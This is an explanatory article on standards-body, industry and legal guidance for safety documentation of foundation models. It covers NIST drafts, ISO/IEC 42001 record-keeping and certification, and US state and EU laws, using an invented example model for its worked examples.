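# Standards-body and industry guidance on safety documentation for foundation models

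## What this guidance is and who issues it

A foundation model is an AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. The best-known examples are the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the highest capability of its time. The developer is the organisation that trains the model and first makes it available. Safety documentation is the developer's written record, whether internal or published, of the harms it considered, the tests it ran, the safeguards it added, and who decided to release the model and why.

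Two kinds of public document come up often, system cards and safety frameworks. A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the report a developer issues with a particular model. A safety framework is a standing policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. For example, a developer might commit in its framework to stronger protection for any model that can carry out serious cyber-attacks, then report in the system card whether a new model can do so.

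Different readers need different things from safety documentation. Executives need test results to decide whether to release a model, and their successors need to be able to reconstruct that decision later. Companies that build products on the model need to know its limits and which precautions the developer has left to others. Auditors check whether the developer did what it promised, while governments and researchers try to assess the risk to people who never agreed to use the model. Some of what internal reviewers must see, such as the exact prompts that defeated a safeguard, would also help an attacker, so the guidance has to cover both what to record and how much of it to publish.

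Outside readers depend heavily on the developer's own account. AI companies can limit the access of independent evaluators or do without them, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), and the US government's testing centre has stopped publishing its research.

### The four issuers

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods and technical guidance and has no power to regulate AI developers. Its Information Technology Laboratory works on measuring the trustworthiness of AI systems and on technical standards. Another unit tests frontier models and writes guidelines for their developers. That unit began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards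 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since the autumn of 2026.

The latest name follows an executive order of 29 September 2026, which directed federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order keeps the government's existing definition of AI, as Space.com explained in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, so the new term does not refer to a more capable class of systems.

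NIST's staff write its guidance, invite public comments, revise the text and publish it without a vote by anyone outside the agency. For the second draft of its misuse guidelines, NIST reviewed comments from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society, according to its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

NIST also runs a consortium of outside organisations, which had more than 290 members according to a March briefing (NIST, 2026). FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes six task groups, including one on documentation cards, and says the consortium admits organisations with relevant skills on a first-come, first-served basis. FedScoop also found no public record of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments, so it is hard to tell how much any member has influenced a text.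 The consortium's input is occasionally documented. For example, the Center issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in training and testing in October 2026, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* names the task group that gave feedback on them.

The US government gives the Center $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. The same article reports that the Center has no permanent leader and that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report by The Information that three senior officials would move to that office. Critics worry that findings could be softened to suit the industry. This concern applies mostly to the Center's future publications, since its guidelines on misuse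 date from January 2025.

The second issuer is the committee ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint technical committee on information technology, and SC 42 is its subcommittee for artificial intelligence. Its members are national standards bodies, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) for the United States and BSI for the United Kingdom. Companies take part through those bodies, which nominate experts to the working groups that draft its documents.

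A text in SC 42 goes through several rounds of comment and then a ballot in which each country has one vote. A draft international standard passes if two thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. The process takes years and tends to produce wording that many countries and industries can accept. Employers usually pay for their experts' time, while membership fees and the sale of standards fund the system. As a result, a member of the public who wants to check a developer's claim against an ISO/IEC standard generally has to buy the standard first.

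Partnership on AI (PAI) is a non-profit organisation that a group of large technology companies founded in 2016. Its partners now include companies, universities, civil society groups and media organisations, and it is funded by corporate partners and charitable foundations. It reaches agreement through consultation and working groups, without national ballots. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* came out of this process in October 2023, and PAI describes it as a living document that will change as capabilities do. Parts of it are now dated. For example, it lists Bard as a chatbot, a name Google has since dropped.

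The Frontier Model Forum has the narrowest membership. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in 2023, Amazon and Meta joined the following year, and the members fund it. Its staff work with specialists from those firms and publish the results as issue briefs and technical reports, without the open comment rounds that NIST holds. The writers have run the tests they describe, which is an advantage. But they also work for, or are paid by, the companies the advice is meant to guide, so the Forum is likely to recommend little that its members would refuse to do.

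### Requirement and recommendation

ISO and IEC use four verbs with fixed meanings. "Shall" marks a requirement, which an organisation must meet to claim conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation, which the drafters consider particularly suitable but an organisation may depart from and still conform. "May" gives permission, and "can" states that something is possible.

If a hypothetical testing standard says that a developer "shall" keep its test results, a developer that discards them does not conform. If it says that the developer "should" have a second team repeat the tests, a developer that skips the repeat still conforms, though a sensible auditor will ask why. A clause saying that the developer "may" store results electronically makes clear that this is allowed. A statement that test results "can" understate a model's abilities creates no obligation.

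Conforming to a standard means meeting all of its requirements, so an organisation cannot conform to a document that contains only recommendations, however detailed. Of the two ISO/IEC standards that matter most here, ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements, and an outside body can certify an organisation against it, while ISO/IEC 42005 is guidance.

The other issuers use looser wording. NIST's guidelines are entirely voluntary, and its draft template for public documentation separates items a developer should include from those it could include. Partnership on AI divides its advice into "baseline" practices, the suggested minimum for meeting the guidance, and "recommended" practices that go beyond that minimum. The word "baseline" may confuse readers used to ISO standards. A baseline practice is closer to a "shall", because a developer who omits it can hardly claim to follow the guidance, but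 Partnership on AI still calls it a suggestion and nobody certifies the result.

None of this guidance creates a legal duty by itself. ISO, IEC, Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum are private bodies without the power to make law, and NIST issues these texts as voluntary guidance. The guidance becomes binding only when someone with the authority to impose a duty, such as a legislature, a regulator or the other party to a contract, requires it. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* gives the example of SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, which procurement rules now require US federal contractors to implement.

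### Processes, decisions and documents

Guidance can govern how an organisation works, the risk decisions it makes about one model, or the document it publishes. People often confuse these three kinds of guidance.

The worked examples all use one invented model, called the example model. It is a general-purpose model with closed weights, meaning that the developer keeps the trained parameters to itself. Customers can use it only through an API, an interface to which their own software sends requests. The developer tested it on 40 cyber-attack tasks, of which it solved 12 without safeguards and 2 with them. A red team of six people spent 200 hours attacking it to find its weaknesses. These figures are also invented and don't indicate how real models perform.

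Guidance on processes covers questions such as who may approve the release of the example model, where the red team's results go, and who checks that the team did its work. This kind of standard is a management system standard, and it applies to the organisation across all its models. A developer could follow it fully and still release something dangerous, because sound procedures don't determine how much danger is acceptable.

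That judgement is part of the decision about the model. The 2 tasks that the example model still solves are part of its residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Somebody has to ask which 2 tasks they are, whether a criminal could get the same help elsewhere, and whether 200 hours of attack is enough to trust the figure. Guidance on risk decisions covers what the developer should consider here and what reasoning to record.

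The content of the published document is a separate issue. Suppose the system card reports the result with safeguards, 2 of 40, but omits the result without them, 12. Every statement in it would be true, but readers couldn't tell how much depends on the safeguards holding. The 12 would be the relevant figure if a thief copied the weights and removed the safeguards. The developer may have recorded both numbers internally and weighed them carefully, so only guidance on what the published document contains would address the omission.

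A developer's claim to follow ISO or NIST guidance means little unless readers know which document the developer is referring to and what that document covers.

### The documents and their status in December 2026

Seven documents or series of documents matter most to a developer who has to produce safety documentation.

| Document | Issuer | Date | Status in December 2026 | What it governs | Publication |
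|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | SC 42 | December 2023 | Final | The organisation's processes | Not required in general; mainly internal records |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | SC 42 | May 2025 | Final | Risk decisions: the impact assessment of one AI system | Not required |
| AI 600-1, generative AI profile | NIST | July 2024 | Final; parent framework under revision | Risk decisions, with some processes | Mainly internal records |
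| AI 800-1, misuse risk | NIST | January 2025 | Second public draft; no final version known | Risk decisions about one model | Yes, a transparency report |
| AI 300-1, documentation templates | NIST | July 2026 | Initial public draft; no later version known | The published document | Yes |
| Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment | Partnership on AI | October 2023 | Living document | All three, by type of model and release | Yes |
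| Issue briefs and technical reports | Frontier Model Forum | From 2024 | Published; not formal standards | Risk decisions and how to report them | In part |

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), in the fourth row, covers the risk that someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm. NIST published the draft under the name of the US AI Safety Institute in the last days of the Biden administration, and the comment period closed on 15 March 2025. NIST does not appear to have published a final version or withdrawn the draft. When it briefed its advisers a year later, its list of the Center's guidelines included AI 800-2, 800-3 and 800-4 but not this document, AI 800-1. Developers can still use the draft, as long as they say that it is a draft and has not changed in almost two years.

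AI 300-1 is a more active project. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, call it a "zero draft", NIST's term for a text it prepares for others to take over. NIST picks a topic after consulting the public, issues an outline, revises a full draft in response to comments, and submits the result to a standards developing organisation as a proposal. Comments on the July draft closed on 16 September 2026. NIST described the next revision as "possibly final", but no such revision was publicly known by December. Even a final zero draft would be a NIST proposal and not yet a standard. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) confirms the plan to submit it, and NIST expects further changes once a standards organisation takes it up.

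Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024) dates the final version of AI 600-1 to 26 July 2024. The document is a profile, meaning that it adapts a general framework, in this case NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, to one kind of technology. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework. In March 2026 NIST still listed the revised framework as upcoming work. Once NIST publishes the revision, parts of the profile may refer to text that no longer exists.

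NIST has begun to renumber its AI publications, so newer versions may have different numbers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026) presents SP 2400-102 as building on the "historical" AI 100-2 series. On the same pattern, AI 800-1 would become SP 2400-801, and a draft with that number came out on 24 November 2026, open for comment until 22 February. Its subject looks narrower, however. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) describes it as a text on measuring uplift, the extra help a person gets from a model compared with working without it, which is only one part of managing misuse risk. The matching number is a reason to read the draft alongside AI 800-1, but it is not enough to show that one replaces the other.

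## Deciding which guidance to follow, and where laws refer to it

A developer that followed all seven documents would write up the same tests several times, so it has to choose which ones to build its records around. The choice depends mainly on whether the law requires a document, whether following it offers a legal defence, whether customers ask for a certificate, and the kind of model and release. The law is worth checking first because a mistake there can lead to a penalty.

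A law can refer to standards through a duty, a description requirement or a defence. A duty requires the developer to follow the standard. A description requirement makes the developer explain how it uses standards, but lets it choose which to use, if any. A defence leaves the developer free to ignore the standard, but a developer that followed it can cite that in its defence if the state sues. None of the laws below imposes a general duty to follow a NIST or ISO/IEC document.

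### Describing the use of standards: California and New York

California's SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, places its heaviest obligations on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

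California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires each of these companies to publish a safety framework, called a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters. The first is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". Others include capability thresholds, outside assessment and the security of model weights.

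The statute doesn't name any standard or define "incorporating". NIST's guidelines and ISO/IEC 42001 are natural candidates, and the Frontier Model Forum's briefs could count as industry consensus. A framework that explained why the developer had rejected every NIST document would arguably satisfy the provision, since it would still describe an approach.

However, the developer must also follow the framework it writes. Suppose SB 53 covers the developer of the example model, and the developer's framework promises to follow NIST AI 800-1 when testing for misuse. If the red team then ignores AI 800-1, the developer has broken its own framework and therefore the law, even though AI 800-1 is a voluntary draft. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), which reproduces the full act. The developer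 can drop the promise later, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about whether the developer complies with its own framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. These rules make specific promises more credible, but they give cautious lawyers a reason to keep promises vague.

SB 53 can make federal guidance binding, but only for reporting critical safety incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so guidance without any deadline would probably not qualify. A developer may then declare that it will follow the designated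 document instead of the state's rules. A developer that makes this declaration and then fails to meet the document's standards violates the act.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the act's framework requirements as copied from California's, and standards again come first on the list. But California's framework "describes how" the developer "approaches" the listed matters, while the text published by the New York State Senate requires one that "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" them. A company that wants one framework for both states should therefore write to New York's level of detail. New York also gives a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to make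 rules, which could eventually settle how much detail is enough.

### Rewarding the use of standards: Texas, Colorado and a California bill

Texas's HB 149 has applied since 1 January 2026 to anyone who develops an AI system offered in the state, whatever the company's size. Among other things, it prohibits systems intended to encourage suicide or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully.

The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) protects a defendant that discovers its own violation through feedback from others, testing (including red-teaming), following guidelines set by state agencies, or an internal review. NIST's generative AI profile matters only for the internal review. A defendant relying on that review must comply substantially with the profile's "most recent version" or with another recognised risk management framework.

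Suppose a product team uses the example model to build a hiring tool that deliberately rejects applicants of one religion. If an internal review uncovers this, the developer needs evidence that it substantially complied with the profile to use the defence, but it doesn't need that evidence if the red team uncovers it.

Law firms have summarised this provision differently. Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature* lists compliance with the NIST profile as a separate ground, beside feedback and testing, which could lead a developer to think that compliance alone is enough. Mondaq's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* treats the provision as protection for companies that discover their own violations. The second reading fits the statute better, because every route depends on the defendant discovering the violation.

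The defence is also of limited use. Most of the prohibitions depend on intent, so a developer whose model causes harm by accident often hasn't broken them. A developer that has broken one gets 60 days' notice before the attorney general can sue, and can avoid the suit by fixing the problem and documenting the fix. Penalties for violations that can't be cured run from $80,000 to $200,000 each.

The statute also doesn't define "substantially complies", which is hard to apply to a document made up of suggestions. A developer that wants the protection should record which of the profile's suggested actions it took and why it skipped the others. Those records would be useful even without the defence, since the attorney general can respond to a complaint by demanding information on training data, performance metrics, known limitations and safeguards.

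The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required more. A developer had to prove that it had discovered and cured its violation and that it otherwise complied with both NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001. In place of those two, it could prove compliance with a recognised framework at least substantially equivalent to the law's own requirements, or with one that the attorney general had designated. Companies using AI for important decisions about consumers could also point to a programme consistent with NIST's framework as evidence of reasonable care, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

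The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), keeps none of those references. It mentions neither NIST nor ISO and contains no defence for following a risk management framework. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it.

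The new law has its own documentation requirements for technology that influences decisions on matters such as jobs, housing, credit and health care. Developers must tell the companies using it about its intended uses, known harmful uses, categories of training data and known limitations, and how to monitor and review its output. They must keep the supporting records for at least three years. Developers no longer have Colorado's defence as a reason to get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

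California's SB 813, in its 2025 form, would instead have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. A certified developer would have gained a defence in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. To be certified, the developer would have had to meet the certifying organisation's own rules rather than a particular NIST or ISO document. Developers can't rely on a bill in court, so the bill was never a reason to choose one document over another.

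### Standards under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act places obligations directly on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which include most foundation models. These companies can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet those obligations. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance.

The Code's transparency chapter encourages signatories to follow established technical standards when they keep the required information. The copyright chapter is stricter and commits them to obey robots.txt, a technical standard that websites use to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. For the most serious risks, the safety and security chapter calls for evaluations that are at least "state-of-the-art". Following NIST or ISO/IEC guidance may help a signatory argue that its methods reach that level,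 but it doesn't prove that they do.

Companies get a stronger legal benefit from following harmonised standards, which European standards organisations adopt at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that conforms to it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities start by assuming the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

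ISO/IEC 42001 gives no such presumption because it is an international standard without that status under the AI Act. It also covers the company's processes, while the Act's obligations for the most capable models concern the models themselves, including their evaluation, risks and security. The certificate can still support the company's claim to have orderly processes, but a regulator would need separate evidence about the model.

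### What "we considered NIST guidance" achieves

The table compares the legal effect of each reference.

| Law or bill | Standards it refers to | Must the developer follow them? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | National and international standards and industry best practices, none named | No, unless its own framework promises to | Requires a description |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | No, but it must comply with its own framework | Requires a detailed description |
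| Texas HB 149 | NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework | No | Rewards following one, as part of a defence |
| Colorado's 2024 law, now replaced | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or an alternative | No | Rewarded following them, as part of a defence |
| Colorado's 2026 law, from January 2027 | None | No | None |
| California SB 813, 2025 bill | The certifying organisation's rules | Only to gain certification | Would have rewarded certification |
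| EU AI Act | Harmonised standards | No | Rewards following them with a presumption of conformity |
| EU Code of Practice | Technical standards, few of them named | Signatories must obey robots.txt | Mostly encourages their use |

Suppose the developer of the example model writes only "we considered NIST guidance" in its safety framework. This could be true and still be a poor description, since it doesn't identify the document or explain what the developer did with it. Whether it is enough for California's SB 53 is open to argument. It clearly isn't a promise to follow the guidance, so the developer could depart from the guidance without violating its framework. If nobody at the company had read any NIST guidance, the sentence could be an unlawful false statement.

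New York requires detail, which makes the same sentence much harder to defend. In Texas the sentence would barely help a developer, because a developer can consider the profile and then reject every suggestion in it. For the same reason, it would not have established Colorado's old defence, and the new Colorado law gives no credit for consulting NIST. An EU regulator would still want evidence that the developer had met its obligations.

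A more useful entry would identify AI 800-1 as the second public draft of January 2025, list the recommendations the red team followed during its 200 hours of testing, and explain any it rejected. Readers could then check the claim against the system card. In Texas the developer would need a similar record for the generative AI profile, since AI 800-1 is a separate draft on misuse and may not count as a recognised risk management framework.

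### Should laws refer to voluntary guidance?

The main argument for these references is that technical guidance can change faster than statutes. Texas's law refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's profile, so it covers each revision without a new vote in the legislature. California's broader wording can cover a standard that did not exist when SB 53 passed. Lawmakers also avoid writing technical rules on subjects that NIST or ISO experts know better.

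But the same flexibility lets NIST, a federal body, change what a legal defence in Texas requires. NIST is revising the framework behind its profile partly on White House instructions, so a political decision could change the evidence a developer needs. HB 149 also doesn't specify whether "most recent" means the version in force when the violation happened, when the developer discovered it or when the case reaches court. A developer should keep a dated copy of the version it used.

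A law can also refer to a document that is unfinished or later withdrawn. If a law tied a defence to the final version of AI 800-1, for example, developers would have nothing to comply with yet. Texas reduces this risk by accepting other recognised frameworks. California's SB 53 avoids depending on any single document, but this lets developers choose the standards they find easiest to meet.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a federal law should let agencies set formal standards and hold companies to them. The advocacy group also complains that SB 53 is hard to update. This complaint is fair for the law's definitions, such as the computing threshold, because a state department can only recommend changes to the legislature each year. It is less convincing for the provision on standards, which names no document that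 could go out of date. The stronger objection is that SB 53 sets no minimum, because a developer can comply by accurately describing a weak approach.

Agency standards would set that minimum, and an agency would be responsible for keeping them current. They would also have to be written differently from most of today's guidance. A regulator can't easily enforce a list of things a developer "could" do, so it would first have to decide which of them to require.

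### Customers and the kind of model

Customers may influence a developer's decision to choose ISO/IEC 42001, the only one of the seven documents that allows certification, more than the law does. Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* claims that large buyers now require their suppliers to follow the standard. Bright Defense sells compliance services and benefits if companies believe this, so a developer would do better to check its own recent contracts and tenders. If few mention the certificate, the money for certification may be better spent on testing.

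For the example model, the test results are a better guide to which guidance to follow than the certificate. Without safeguards, the model solves 12 of 40 cyber-attack tasks, so misuse is a serious concern and AI 800-1 is a sensible place to start. The Forum's briefs can help with reporting the tests, and NIST's AI 300-1 can help with the public document. If the developer planned to release the weights, users could remove the safeguards, so it should look early at Partnership on AI's guidance, which varies with the type of release. If a model had little capacity for misuse but would help to screen job applicants, its developer might start with ISO/IEC 42005, because the applicants would be the people at risk.

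## Keeping the internal record that ISO/IEC 42001 requires

A developer needs records that someone else can find and trust a year later, whichever guidance it follows for its tests. Of the seven documents, only ISO/IEC 42001:2023 makes keeping such records a requirement in ISO's sense. ISO sells the text, but India adopted it unchanged, so readers can also check the wording in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024).

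### How a management system standard works

A management system is the set of policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation runs part of its work. ISO 9001 applies the idea to quality and ISO/IEC 27001 to information security. Under ISO/IEC's *Harmonized approach for management system standards* (2021), all such standards share the same clause numbers, titles and core wording. A company that already follows ISO/IEC 27001 will therefore recognise much of ISO/IEC 42001 and can often extend its procedures to AI.

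The clauses form a cycle. The organisation decides what the system covers (clause 4), sets a policy (5), plans for risks (6), provides people and documents (7), carries out its plans (8), checks the results (9) and corrects what went wrong (10).

Most of these clauses concern how an organisation makes and follows plans, and few specify what the plans must contain. The standard defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. If the developer of the example model planned to test the model on 40 cyber-attack tasks and did so, the developer carried out that part of its plan, even if 400 tasks would have been wiser.

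Clauses 4 to 10 apply to every organisation that claims conformity. Annex A adds 38 controls, which are measures that change or maintain a risk, such as logging how people use a model. The organisation selects the controls it needs. Annex B gives guidance on implementing each one.

### What clauses 4 to 10 require in writing

The table lists the main records, with an invented entry for the example model beside each one.

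| Clause | What the organisation must document | Entry for the example model |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3 Scope | The boundaries of the management system | Training, testing and running the model behind the API |
| 5.2 AI policy | Top management's commitments, including to meet applicable requirements | A short policy that the chief executive has signed |
| 6.1.2 and 8.2 Risk assessment | The process, and the results of every assessment | The rating for cyber misuse, with the 12 of 40 result |
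| 6.1.3 and 8.3 Risk treatment | The process, the necessary controls and the results | The safeguards, with the 2 of 40 result |
| 6.1.4 and 8.4 Impact assessment | The results of every assessment | The harm to people whose data an attacker steals |
| 6.2 AI objectives | The objectives, which must be measurable if practicable | "Run all 40 tasks before every update" |
| 7.2 Competence | Evidence that staff are competent | Qualifications of the six red-team members |
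| 9.1 Monitoring | Evidence of the results | Monthly counts of blocked requests |
| 9.2 Internal audit | Evidence of the audit programme and its results | The audit plan and findings |
| 9.3 Management review | Evidence of the results | Minutes that show what executives decided |
| 10.2 Corrective action | Each failure to meet a requirement, the action taken and its result | A missed test and the fix |

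Clause 8.1 adds a general rule. The organisation must have enough documented information to be confident that it carried out its processes as planned.

The scope deserves attention because, if the organisation is part of a larger company, "top management" means the people who direct the part within the scope. A company could therefore limit the scope to its API business. The head of that business could then approve the policy and lead the management review, and the parent company's chief executive might never see either.

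The organisation also sets its own criteria for separating acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. Its risk assessment must cover the possible consequences for the organisation, individuals and societies, and how likely they are. The method must give consistent, valid and comparable results when repeated. The impact assessment, for which ISO/IEC 42005 offers a method, looks at how the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people. The organisation uses the results in its risk assessment. It must repeat both assessments at planned intervals and when someone proposes a significant change.

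Designated managers must approve the risk treatment plan and accept the residual risk. The clause doesn't expressly require this approval or the risk criteria to be in writing, but in practice a developer should write both down, because it would struggle to show an auditor an unwritten limit or a spoken approval. Anyone who later wants to know who decided that 2 of 40 was acceptable will look for that approval first.

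### Creating and controlling documents

ISO calls all these records "documented information", meaning information that an organisation must control and maintain, together with the medium that holds it. The organisation chooses the format, so a policy, a database of test results and a recorded meeting can all qualify. Clause 7.5 covers the records that the standard requires and any others that the organisation decides it needs. The amount can vary with the organisation's size, the complexity of its processes and the competence of its staff, so a small laboratory may need far fewer documents than a large company.

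When someone creates or updates a document, the organisation must ensure that it has:

- suitable identification, such as a title, date, author or reference number
- a suitable format and medium
- review and approval.

After that, the organisation must keep the document available to those who need it and protect it from leaks, improper use and unauthorised changes. It must also manage access, storage, version control, retention and disposal where they apply.

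Suppose a red-team member keeps a spreadsheet called "cyber results final" in a personal folder, containing only the figure 2/40. Six months later, nobody can tell which model version the team tested or which safeguards were on. The author could also have changed the figure after release without leaving a trace. A record that met clause 7.5 would have an identifier, a date and a reviewer, and the system holding it would track changes. A sensible developer would also record the model and safeguard versions, and restrict access to the prompts that defeated the safeguards.

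Clause 7.5 doesn't set a retention period, so the developer has to choose one and should make it long enough to cover any legal duty, such as the three years in Colorado's new law. The clause also applies to outside documents that the organisation needs for planning, so a developer that tests against the January 2025 draft of NIST AI 800-1 should keep an identified copy of that draft.

### The documentation controls in Annex A

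Several Annex A controls cover what the developer records about a system and what it tells others. Each "shall" in the annex applies once the organisation has selected that control.

Control A.6.2.7 requires the developer to decide what technical documentation each group needs, such as users, partners and supervisory authorities, and to provide it in a suitable form. Annex B suggests including the system's purpose, instructions, error rates and other limitations, design choices, and test records. The developer of the example model could give its customers instructions and known limitations, and give a regulator the full test results.

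Under A.6.2.8, which covers event logs, the organisation "shall determine" at which stages logging "should be enabled", with the period of use as the minimum. Read strictly, this requires the developer to decide when to log but only recommends the logging itself. Suggested log contents include the time of each use and any outputs outside the system's intended range.

Control A.4.3 requires information about the data resources behind the system, and A.7.2 to A.7.6 add requirements on data management, acquisition, quality, provenance and preparation. Annex B suggests recording sources, quantities, rights such as copyright, and known biases. A developer that trains on billions of web pages can't write a history for each page, but recording the origin of each dataset could be enough, because A.7.5 requires a documented process for recording provenance and doesn't fix the level of detail.

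A.8.2 requires the developer to give users the "necessary" information. Annex B suggests covering topics such as accuracy, potential harms and the need for human oversight. It also advises the developer to document how it decided what to tell people, so an auditor can examine that record if the user guide for the example model doesn't mention cyber-attacks.

A.8.3, "External reporting", requires the developer to provide a channel through which outsiders can report harm. Despite its title, it is not a duty to publish. A security researcher who found that the example model would help with a break-in could use this channel. Staff have a separate one under A.3.3, and Annex B recommends options for anonymity and protection from reprisals.

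A.8.4 requires a plan for telling users about incidents. It sets no deadline, so any deadline must come from laws, contracts or the developer's own policy. A.8.5 requires the developer to identify and document what it must report to interested parties. It doesn't create a duty to publish test results if no law or contract does.

### How a developer can exclude a control

The statement of applicability lists the controls an organisation needs and justifies including or excluding each one. To produce it, the organisation assesses its risks and decides how to treat them. It then works out which controls it needs, compares them with Annex A to check for omissions, and adds its own controls where the annex falls short. It does not have to adopt every control in Annex A.

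Acceptable reasons for excluding a control include that the risk assessment found it unnecessary, that no law or other external requirement calls for it, or that an exception applies. A law firm that uses the example model through the API could reasonably exclude the control on managing development data, because it doesn't train or develop anything. The model's developer will find exclusions harder to justify, because it trains the model, runs it and sells access.

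Suppose the developer excludes event logging on the grounds that its customers value privacy. An auditor should compare this explanation with the risk assessment. If the assessment relies on monitoring to catch people who try the same attack repeatedly, the developer has excluded a control that its own assessment depends on. The developer would do better to include the control and limit what the logs contain and how long it keeps them.

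The developer can't use the statement to exempt itself from clauses 4 to 10. Even if it excludes A.5.3, the control on documenting impact assessments, clauses 6.1.4 and 8.4 still require it to document the results. ISO labels Annex B "normative", which normally signals binding text, but almost all of the annex uses "should". An organisation must consider the annex's advice when it implements a control, but it doesn't have to justify rejecting any of that advice in the statement.

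### Following one record through the system

Suppose that, before testing, the developer of the example model decides to accept the cyber-attack risk only if the model solves at most 4 of the 40 tasks with safeguards on. The developer chooses this limit itself because ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't supply one.

The safety team then opens entry R-17 in its risk register, about criminals using the API to break into company networks. The team estimates the likelihood and consequences of such an attack and records that the model solved 12 of 40 tasks without safeguards. Because this result is above the limit, the team plans to filter harmful requests and keep logs to detect repeated attempts. It adds the matching controls to the statement of applicability. The red team attacks the safeguarded model for 200 hours, and testers run the 40 tasks again, of which the model solves 2. The head of safety, who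 has authority to accept the residual risk, signs the entry.

Three months after release, engineers update the model. An internal auditor notices that R-17 still refers to the old version, because nobody repeated the assessment when the engineers proposed the change. The auditor records a nonconformity, ISO's term for a failure to meet a requirement. Testers run the tasks on the updated model, which now solves 5 with safeguards on. The developer withdraws the update, repairs the filter and tests again until the model solves only 2, as before.

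Clause 10.2 also requires the developer to look for the cause. The developer finds that the release software did not require a test result, so engineers change it to block any update without one. Someone later checks that the block works and records the outcome. At the next management review, executives see the missed assessment, the result of 5 and the correction. They decide to pay for a second red team, and the minutes record their decision.

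An outside auditor who wanted to test this system could choose R-17 as a sample. She might ask:

- which version of the entry was in force on the day of the update
- whether the head of safety really had authority to accept the risk
- what evidence shows that two of the six red-team members were competent
- which test logs support the figure of 2 of 40
- where R-17 appears in the minutes of the management review.

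The auditor could also interview an engineer about the release block, then watch what happens when someone submits an update without a test result. Interviews, observation and document reviews are the methods listed in NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist that India's accreditation board uses to examine certifiers. The auditor has to check that the developer identified the controls its risk assessment called for. The checklist doesn't require her to run the 40 tasks herself or decide whether 4 was a sensible limit.

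### How certification works

An organisation can conform to ISO/IEC 42001 without a certificate. To get one, it hires a certification body to audit it. Certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems. Since July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 has added rules for AI. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) describes AI certification as a new market that needs specific competence criteria. NABCB reproduces both sets of rules clause by clause.

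The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the certifier studies the documents to understand how the client designed its system and whether the client is ready for a full audit. In stage 2, auditors check whether the client has implemented the system and follows its own policies, objectives and procedures. For the example model, the certifier would check in stage 1 whether a written retesting procedure exists, and auditors should find failures like the missed assessment behind R-17 in stage 2.

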